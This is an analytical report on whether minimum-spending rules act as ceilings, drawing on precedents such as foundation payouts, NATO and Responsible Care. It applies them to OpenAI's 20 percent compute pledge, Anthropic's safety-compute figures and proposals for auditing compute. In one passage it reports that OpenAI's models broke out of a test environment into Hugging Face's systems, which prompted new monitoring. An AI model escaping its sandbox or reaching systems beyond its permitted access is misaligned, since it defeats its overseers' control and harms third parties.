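Almost half the foundations have rates in the half-point band that starts at the 5 percent minimum, and far fewer are in the bands on either side. One respondent said the foundation sets its rate by working out what the tax form requires, rather than choosing it strategically. Sato concludes that the minimum works as a ceiling.

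The bunching shows that the rule influences many foundations, but not whether it raises or lowers their payouts. About 40 percent of the sample pays 5.5 percent or more, so not every foundation stays close to the minimum. Only 8 percent of the foundations Candid contacted replied, and official figures are a little higher. The IRS, the US tax agency, puts the median payout at 5.5 percent for 2018 and 5.71 percent for 2022. Flannery (2023) calculated rates from tax returns for 2015 to 2021 and also found that the typical foundation paid just above 5 percent.

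No group of similar foundations is exempt from the rule, so the best available comparison is with other institutions that expect to last forever. US universities face no such minimum on their endowments and typically spend between 4 and 5 percent a year. An endowment that spends much more than its long-run return after inflation will shrink, so university trustees and foundation boards have the same reason to stop near 5 percent. This suggests that many foundations would choose to spend close to the minimum or somewhat below it if there were no rule, and that the rule raises payouts more often than it lowers them. The comparison is loose because universities depend on their endowments for salaries and scholarships, whereas a foundation can cut its grants without closing a department.

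In a small recent test of whether a leader can pull others above a minimum, one foundation's example moved some boards but not the typical one. In early 2025, after federal cuts to nonprofit funding, the MacArthur Foundation promised to pay out at least 6 percent for two years and urged other foundations to follow. In Candid's survey, 27 percent of foundations reported a higher rate than the year before, but some attributed this to accounting or timing, and the median stayed at 5 percent for the fifth year running. Foundations had little to gain by copying MacArthur, because they don't compete for customers and few people choose where to work or whom to praise by payout rate.

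The tax code used to contain such a reward, but it could discourage foundations from temporarily giving more. Until 2020, a foundation could halve its 2 percent tax on investment income by paying out more than its own average over the previous five years. A foundation that normally paid out 5 percent and paid out 7 percent in an emergency would raise its five-year average to 5.4 percent. It would then lose the lower tax rate if it returned to 5 percent. Congress replaced the two rates with a flat 1.39 percent. An AI developer would face a similar deterrent if regulators or journalists compared its safety spending each year with its highest past spending.

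### NATO's defense guideline

At a summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO members agreed that those spending less than 2 percent of national output on defense would aim to move toward that level within a decade, and that those already above it would aim to stay there. NATO publishes every member's figure each year but has no penalty for missing the guideline, so its enforcement is closer to that of a voluntary AI pledge than the enforcement of India's rule or the foundation payout is.

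Only three members met the guideline in 2014: the United States, the United Kingdom and Greece. By NATO's estimates from June 2024, 23 did.

| Member | 2014 | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Greece | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Germany | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spain | 0.9% | 1.3% |

These changes don't fit a ceiling. Two of the three countries above the guideline raised their share. The third, the United States, lowered its share as it wound down its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but remained far above 2 percent. Poland passed the guideline and continued to raise its share.

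The increases may be a response to Russia, which annexed Crimea six months before the Wales summit and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The timing suggests that the invasion was the larger cause. NATO's European members and Canada together spent 1.4 percent of output on defence in 2014, only about 1.5 percent in 2019, and 2.0 percent in 2024. Pressure from Washington also grew over these years, which makes the guideline's own effect even harder to isolate.

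Sweden is a rough comparison because it joined NATO only in 2024. In 2020, when NATO's spending guideline did not apply to it, Sweden decided to raise its defense budget by about 40 percent over five years. Fear of Russia was therefore enough to produce a large increase. The guideline may have affected how governments argued about budgets more than how much they spent overall, because it gave ministers and allies a number to cite.

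Among NATO members, the United Kingdom is the most likely to have kept its defense spending up because of the 2 percent guideline. Its spending had been falling as a share of GDP, and in 2015 it promised to stay at 2 percent. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 2016 that Britain would have missed the figure without changes in what it counted as defense spending, though NATO's definitions permitted those changes. A published minimum can thus keep spending up while also encouraging governments to count more items toward it.

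NATO replaced the 2 percent minimum once most members had reached it. At The Hague in June 2025, members agreed to spend 5 percent by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defense and up to 1.5 percent for related items such as infrastructure and cyber defense. Spain's government said that about 2.1 percent would be enough for its own military needs. Its position shows how a government can use an old minimum to argue against a new one, but it is hard to classify as a ceiling effect because Spain had spent well under 2 percent for years.

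### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the nearest precedent for a voluntary safety code among competing firms. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Companies committed to codes of practice on areas including pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes mostly covered how to manage these risks and set no common limit on pollution.

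For its first decade or so, the program had no outside audits and no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes. But US law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so researchers could compare members with other chemical companies.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares members and nonmembers of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, from 1987 to 1996. Companies with higher emissions for their size and industry were more likely to join. After joining, members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. However, members were already larger and better known, and might have improved slowly even without the programme.

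Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They studied more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress. The estimate depends on a factor that influenced whether a firm joined but did not otherwise affect its pollution, an assumption that is always open to dispute. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that the program reduced pollution.

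Membership may have replaced effort, because a company that could show regulators and neighbors its Responsible Care logo perhaps felt less pressure to lower its emissions. This is a worse form of the pass-mark problem, because a company could display the logo without meeting the standard behind it. It is not quite a ceiling effect, since many of these companies may never have met the codes in full.

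The same program seems to have worked much better against accidents. In a companion study, also from 2013, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that participation reduced the chance of an accident at a plant by about two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside the plant. A code that shares good practice may be enough when a company already wants the result, but when it doesn't, someone has to check that it complies.

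From the mid-2000s, the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The pollution estimates stop in 2001, before this change, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programs without outside certification. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US plants certified under ISO 14001, a similar international standard for environmental management with outside audits, cut their emissions faster than other plants. Plants that volunteer for an audit may be better run anyway, although the study tries to adjust for that. Certification confirms that a company has a working system for managing pollution, not that its pollution is below a set level. It makes it harder for a company to remain a member without such a system, but gives it no reason to go beyond the standard.

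### Which of these cases an AI pledge resembles

| | Cost of missing the minimum | What outsiders can see | Reward for exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's rule | An explanation at first, penalties since 2021 | Yearly company filings | Goodwill, which the rule seems to have diluted |
| Foundation payout | A tax on the shortfall | Public tax returns | Very little |
| NATO guideline | Criticism from allies | Yearly figures for each member | Protection against a visible threat |
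| Responsible Care before certification | No explicit sanction | Membership, plus pollution reports required by law | Fewer accidents, but little credit for lower pollution |

Enforcement mostly affected firms and governments spending below the minimum, and it doesn't explain which of those above it cut back. The clearest ceiling effect occurred in India while companies could still explain a shortfall instead of paying, but NATO's guideline was equally unenforced and had no similar effect. Differences in the reward for spending above the minimum explain the two cases better. India's high spenders lost some of the distinction they had gained from their spending, whereas Poland's reason for spending 4 percent of GDP on defense grew stronger after it had passed 2 percent.

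Public disclosure didn't prevent a ceiling either. Rajya Sabha's *CSR Fund Utilization in the Country* (2024) records that India's companies file their CSR spending in a public registry, and the firms that cut spending were large ones whose figures were already on record. Publishing exact figures helps prevent a ceiling only if somebody rewards companies for spending 4 percent rather than 2. Disclosure does make it easier to detect shortfalls and companies that join a programme in name only, as the pollution reports did for Responsible Care.

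An AI developer's own pledge most resembles Responsible Care before certification. No one fines the developer for missing it, the developer largely decides what counts, and much of the harm from a failure could fall on outsiders. Outsiders can see even less than they could with Responsible Care, because no law makes developers report safety spending the way chemical plants report toxic releases. These features make a developer more likely to fall short of its pledge than to treat it as a ceiling. It will probably keep up the work that also prevents costly failures in its own products, just as chemical companies reduced accidents, but fall behind on work that mainly benefits other people.

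The Indian case becomes the closer match if governments or an industry accord set one spending figure for every developer. Some developers now use safety to distinguish themselves from their rivals, much as India's high spenders used philanthropy, and a common figure would make that harder. A cut by one developer could also matter a great deal, because there are so few at the frontier that one could supply more than half of the industry's safety spending, as ten firms did in Dharmapala and Khanna's sample. NATO's experience suggests that such a developer would keep spending above the common figure if it saw the danger as close and as a threat to itself.

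## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 is the best-documented promise by an AI developer to spend a stated amount on safety. OpenAI made it while setting up Superalignment, a research team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence (AI much smarter than people).

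In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, one of the effort's two leaders, added on Twitter that 20 percent "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But OpenAI left out several facts that anyone would need to check whether it kept the promise.

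* OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured. It also didn't explain whether "secured" covered only the chips it was already using or also capacity it had ordered for later years.
* It set no timetable within the four years, so it could spread the compute evenly or leave most of it to the end.
* It was unclear about who would receive the compute. The opening paragraph promises it to "this effort", right after introducing the new team. Further down, OpenAI promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams to contribute".
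* It didn't offer to report how much compute it had used, and it named no outsider who would check.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had on one date, but reporters soon left out the date. The South China Morning Post presented the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which sounds like a fifth of whatever the company has at any time.

### How much compute the pledge could mean

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next four years. The numbers are invented, but AI developers' compute has grown quickly enough to make them a fair illustration. The table shows how many units safety research would get under different readings of the pledge.

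| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original 100 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of the original 100 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

The top row is closest to the pledge's wording. Five units a year is 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and under 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the whole period, safety research gets 20 units out of 4,000, or half a percent. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the company's compute over that period would expect 800 units, forty times as much.

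If "secured" included orders for later years, the pledge was larger. With 1,000 units on order for the four years, a fifth would be 200 units, or 5 percent of what the company ended up using. But any pledge tied to a past total becomes a smaller share of a firm's budget as the firm grows, even if the firm keeps its word.

The Superalignment team didn't know which reading applied either. According to a person familiar with its work, quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The amount could have been 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

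OpenAI had a legitimate research reason to leave most of the compute until late. It planned to first build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. Waiting also means that keeping the pledge takes a much smaller share of the company's compute. In the example, 17 units would take up 17 percent of that compute in the first year and 0.6 percent in the fourth. If Gan's model is right that early safety research protects more than late research, the late units would also do less for safety.

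### Refused requests and the end of the team

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at the company and formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other jobs.

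Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular budget was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

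Leike's public account is milder but consistent with this. In posts explaining his resignation, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had been there from the start. The sources also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. On either account, the team's budget depended on how well someone argued for it each quarter. The team wouldn't have needed a powerful advocate if OpenAI's managers had treated the pledge as binding.

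It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. Only about ten of the 48 months had passed, and at an even pace the team would have received a little over a fifth of the promised compute. Falling well short of the full 20 percent was therefore consistent with the wording. The refusals and the closure are better evidence of a broken promise, since a company that planned to spend much more later would have had little reason to break up the team it had set up to do the work.

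OpenAI responded that the work would continue elsewhere. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift from theories about controlling future systems toward tests of models already in development.

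In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He said some of the remaining staff had joined teams where they could pursue similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo's estimate covers more than the Superalignment team and doesn't measure compute, but a group that has lost about half its researchers will probably run fewer experiments.

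### The restatement of 2024

On August 1, 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to devoting "at least 20%" of its compute to safety efforts "across the entire company", and he presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes the post. In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI likewise wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company and that it was still upholding it.

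| | Announcement, July 2023 | Letter to senators, 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 percent | At least 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
| Share of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | "The computing resources", with no date |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety | Safety efforts across the company |
| Period | Four years | Several years | None given |

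OpenAI's critics argue that this rewrote the promise. OpenAI had announced the compute and the team together, and people inside and outside the company understood that the compute was for the team. OpenAI says it never promised the compute to a single team. The 2023 text supports that narrow point, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't support the wider claim that the pledge had always covered safety of every kind. OpenAI described Superalignment's work as coming "in addition to" its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. It wanted many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety in general.

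Suppose OpenAI already planned to use 12 units of compute over the four years on the safety of its current products. Under the 2023 wording, it had to use another 20 on superintelligence alignment, for a total of 32. Under the restatement, the 12 units count toward the 20, so OpenAI has to add only 8 more, and none of those have to go to research on superintelligence.

Growth in compute makes the restated pledge even easier to meet. In the example with 4,000 units, a company that used 1 percent of its compute on safety each year would use 40 units in all, twice what it had promised. OpenAI may therefore have met the restated pledge some time ago, even if the Superalignment team received almost no compute.

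Altman's post also encouraged the misunderstanding about the total, because it left out the phrase "secured to date". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described a pledge of at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Windows Central made a different mistake. It quoted Altman's "at least" but told readers that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20%" to safety, which turned the minimum into a maximum. A company could satisfy that wording by spending only 3 percent.

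The 20 percent in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is the extra compute that new monitoring requires and is unrelated to the pledge.

### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that figure counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips are slower.

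Tech Brew's summary doesn't give the total behind the percentage. If the total is the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team got 1 or 2 of its 20 units in ten months, less than half of what an even pace would have given it. If the total is all the compute OpenAI was using at the time, the team may have been on schedule. But five units a year would be 1 to 2 percent of the total only if OpenAI's compute had already grown from 100 units to somewhere between 250 and 500. That would be very fast growth for a single year, so the team was probably behind, though the percentage alone can't prove it.

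When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." That reply doesn't address the 1 to 2 percent figure. Altman's comment to the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects" bears more directly on the restated pledge. If safety-adjacent projects count toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet the pledge with even less work on safety itself.

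Former OpenAI staff also gave sworn evidence in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate safety team, testified in May that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. The date is probably wrong for Superalignment, since Kahn had reported its closure in May 2024. Campbell agreed that OpenAI's commercial products required computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

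Sutskever testified a few days later. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) covers his testimony on Altman's firing and return but, like the report on Campbell, gives no figure for the team's compute. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise on compute.

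### A shortfall and not a ceiling

Kahn's sources describe refusals of compute at a small fraction of the pledged 20 percent, and nobody in his account used the pledge as a reason to refuse. If the pledge had acted as a ceiling, the team would have reached 20 percent and managers would have refused it more compute because it had already had its share.

OpenAI's behavior fits the simplest market model, in which a firm is likely to miss an ambitious pledge that nobody enforces. Chips that went to the Superalignment team couldn't train or run products, and no outsider could see how many the team had. If the team's quarterly budgets reflect what OpenAI was willing to spend, it may have pledged ten times that amount.

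It is surprising that OpenAI set itself such a high number. One possible explanation is that Sutskever meant the pledge seriously and lost the power to enforce it. Another is that OpenAI could gain recruits and publicity in 2023, while most of the cost would come over the following four years. The announcement also invited machine learning researchers to apply for jobs, and a large compute budget helps attract them. Breaking the pledge may have led some staff to resign later, which would be a delayed penalty for OpenAI, but they had other reasons to leave as well.

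None of this shows that the pledge did harm. Without it, OpenAI might have given the team half a percent of its compute, or never have created the team. In either case, the pledge would have raised spending on safety even though OpenAI fell far short of it. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have spent without the pledge, and comparing its spending with its earlier budgets would help little because the fight over Altman's job changed so much at the company.

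The evidence for the shortfall comes mostly from anonymous sources. They told Kahn they withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. This is believable, since former staff who criticized the company could lose their shares under its exit agreements at the time. But several may have been unhappy about losing their team, and readers can't tell how many had seen OpenAI's full compute budget. Some may also have spoken to the New Yorker, so the two reports aren't necessarily independent. Leike, who put his name to his complaint, wrote of struggling for compute but gave no percentage.

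OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used on superintelligence alignment. It has until July 2027 to keep the promise as written. In the invented example, it could deliver all 20 units in the final year by using about 0.7 percent of that year's compute.

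## What AI developers spend on safety and how it could be checked

No law requires AI developers to report what they spend on safety, and few have volunteered a figure. Anthropic gave the clearest one in September 2026, when it estimated how it had divided its research compute during one week in July.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it uses its compute. In the week from July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Soni reported that the safety share was about 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out.

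The 12 percent figure covers only AI-led research, which the 6 percent figure already includes, so the two shouldn't be added together. If AI-led research used a quarter of the research compute, it would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety would take 4 percent of the remaining research compute.

Reporters read these numbers differently. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the 6 to 12 percent as going to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes took the 12 percent to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Soni's reading matches that of Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and is probably right. Customers and recruits who learn about safety shares from the news would struggle to reward the right company.

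Anthropic classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so 6 percent is a low estimate. If a tenth of the research compute served both purposes equally, counting it as safety work would give 16 percent. Anthropic had no minimum to meet, so it had little to gain from counting it that way. Under an 8 percent minimum, the same company might be able to comply just by reclassifying this compute.

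The figure also leaves out spending on staff. Anthropic cautioned, according to Business Today, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, and safety gets 6 percent of the compute but a fifth of the researchers. Its safety spending is then $440 million, or 8.8 percent of the combined budget. Staff are a large enough expense for this to matter. They made up about 15 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese developers, according to figures the research group Epoch AI took from the companies' share prospectuses.

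A single week may also be unusual. If safety uses 6 of 100 units of compute one week and a large training run adds 50 units the next, the safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent even though the safety teams still use 6 units.

### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a figure from August 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers.

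OpenAI's monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of all its research compute. If the covered work uses a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring adds 2 percent to the company's total. If monitoring covered everything, it would make up a sixth of the new total (20 units out of 120). Outsiders can't compare the two companies until OpenAI publishes how much work the monitoring covers.

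The two figures also count different activities. OpenAI's covers running a safeguard, not research into making models safer. Anthropic also runs safeguards. Soni reports that the company screens every action by its research agents before they carry it out, but doesn't say how much compute this uses.

Neither figure includes the cost of delaying training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A delay like this could cost a developer more than its safety research budget without changing its safety share.

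### Published papers and company accounts

Outsiders can count what developers publish. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a language model classify each by its title. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke suggests that Anthropic's drop may only mean that its product teams have become more vocal.

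This is the only measure here that covers several companies over several years, but it is a poor guide to spending. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke's program missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. The biggest problem is that developers keep most of their capability research secret. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 10 of the capability projects. Safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 2 capability projects, the safety share of its publications rises to 83 percent.

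A company's accounts are harder to misread because investors can sue over them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't set a safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

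Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users, and includes spending on safety. The Indian Express puts compute and infrastructure expenses for those six months at $8.95 billion. Safety compute would have cost Anthropic roughly $390 million in that half-year if both figures cover the same spending, all the compute not used for paying customers went to research, and the July week was typical. Each of those assumptions could be far from true.

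In the filing, Anthropic also describes its compute as a single pool that it can reallocate among uses. A safety team could therefore lose half its chips in a week without any change in the company's total spending.

### The proposed minimums on the same scale

Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share is measured in money, so salaries would count toward it. The developer that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers would need to spend about $1.67 billion, nearly four times its $440 million. Even if it moved every researcher to safety, it would need to give safety a sixth of its research compute.

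AI Futures Project calculates percentages from a developer's total compute. In its example, developers would have to use 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Compute that a developer donates to nonprofit safety researchers would also count toward the 25 percent.

| Figure | What counts as safety | The total |
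|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Work that serves safety more than capability | Research compute in one week |
| Anthropic, about 12% | The same | Compute for research that AI carried out |
| OpenAI, about 20% extra | Monitoring | Compute cost of the work it covers |
| Bengio and colleagues, at least a third | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budget |
| AI Futures Project, 5% rising to perhaps 25% | Published safety research and donated compute | All compute |

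The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety, by its own strict count, is a smaller share of its total compute. If research takes half the total, safety gets 3 percent, and if research takes 73 percent, safety gets 4.4 percent. Research would have to take 83 percent for safety to reach 5 percent of the total. Even the low opening minimum of 5 percent would therefore probably make Anthropic do more, and the 25 percent minimum would require a several-fold increase. So a ceiling effect at 5 percent is less of a worry than it would be if leading developers already devoted 15 percent to safety.

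### Why nobody can test for a ceiling effect yet

Comparing the share of resources that developers devote to safety before and after a minimum is introduced requires data from several periods, but the only available data cover one week at one company. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar data regularly, but acknowledges that they have no standard method.

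Even a good series could mislead if developers start to slow capability research at the same time. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the industry coordinates on pacing. If a developer uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for safety research, safety gets just under 6 percent of research compute. If the developer then cuts capability research to 20 percent and leaves safety research unchanged, safety's share rises to almost 17 percent. An analyst who saw only the shares would conclude that the company had nearly tripled its safety effort. Publishing the amount of compute along with the share would prevent this mistake.

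The most useful step would be for several developers to start measuring their safety spending now, using the same definition, before anyone agrees on a minimum, because once a minimum exists, each company has a reason to revise its earlier figures.

### Logging and auditing compute

Dean and Larsen propose a four-step method for producing such figures. They want to use it to verify that a developer has limited its capability research, but the same records could support a safety minimum.

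1. The developer logs all its compute in a database, measured in hours of use on its AI chips. Each entry records who ran the work, on which chips and when. Entries for research include the code and data, and also point to any further jobs or AI agents the work started. Entries for customer use record whether the developer later trains on the output.
2. It converts different chips to one unit and estimates how much capacity sat idle. AI systems and people then sort the work into capability and other uses. Anything that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
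3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the likely errors and the rates for converting chips. It also describes a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that it classed as not advancing capability.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, the developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. They add another 2 percent because the developer later trains on a little of the output it produces for customers, which brings the total to 66 percent. With pacing, that total falls to 20 percent, and the share used for customers rises from 21 to 51 percent.

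The random sample takes little effort and is a fairly strong check. Dean and Larsen would draw projects in proportion to their compute, so bigger projects are more likely to appear. If a developer has mislabeled a tenth of the compute, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including a false entry. If it has mislabeled 2 percent, the chance is about 45 percent for one disclosure, but close to certain over a year of fresh samples. A reader still has to recognize the false entry from a description that the developer wrote.

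Dean and Larsen want the figures in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety framework that California law already requires large developers to publish, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect executives and directors to check the numbers more carefully if they face liability.

They consider the basic method too weak to withstand a company that wants to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be enough to tell whether capability research uses 66 percent of compute or 20 percent. But if the error is 6 percent of all compute, it exceeds the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example. If it is 6 percent of the capability total, it is still about 4 percent of all compute. An auditor could therefore confirm a large cut in capability research and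 still be unable to tell whether a developer had met a 5 percent safety minimum. A 25 percent minimum would be much easier to check.

Some checks also depend on what the developer will let others see. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's pace of development, for which the company shared internal data and let METR interview its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. An auditor checking what share of a developer's spending goes to safety would run into the same problem, since the best evidence that a project isn't capability research is often in the details of the project.

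### Raising the share without doing more safety work

The simplest way to cheat is to call a capability project safety research. To make this harder, Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capability work, though they ignore activities that use very little compute. A rule that counted everything an AI company does as capability work would, they note, be easy to apply and hard to evade, but it would never give a developer credit for safety.

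A strict definition also works for a safety minimum, because it leaves doubtful projects out of the safety total. However, developers then get no credit for safety research that also makes models more useful, which they have the most reason to do anyway. If they respond by moving researchers to projects that clearly serve only safety, the minimum has led to safety work they would not otherwise have done. But they may also drop a valuable mixed project for a less valuable one that counts toward the minimum.

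AI Futures Project would make developers publish the research they do with compute set aside for safety, which would mostly avoid the need to judge whether each project counts as safety research. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every rival. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's real models, since publication would reveal how those work. The group would therefore let developers withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve further redactions. It considers confidential research a competitive alternative to publication, provided auditors also estimate how much the findings would improve the developer's models.

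Developers can also raise their reported safety share by reducing the total compute they report. Dean and Larsen worry that compute used outside the company can distort the figures even when nobody intends to deceive. For example, a developer that uses 4 units of compute for safety and 64 for capability could pay another firm to generate training data that would otherwise take 20 of the 64 units. Its reported safety share would then rise from 6 to 8 percent. AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors would have trouble detecting some violations, because some customers don't allow the developer to keep transcripts of their use.

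A developer could also overstate its safety share by giving the safety team older chips. Suppose the team gets 10 of every 100 chip-hours, all on chips a third as powerful as the rest. It has 10 percent of the hours but only 3.6 percent of the computing power. Dean and Larsen's conversion to one unit corrects for this if the auditor checks the conversion rates. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team its oldest hardware, which suggests the problem isn't hypothetical.

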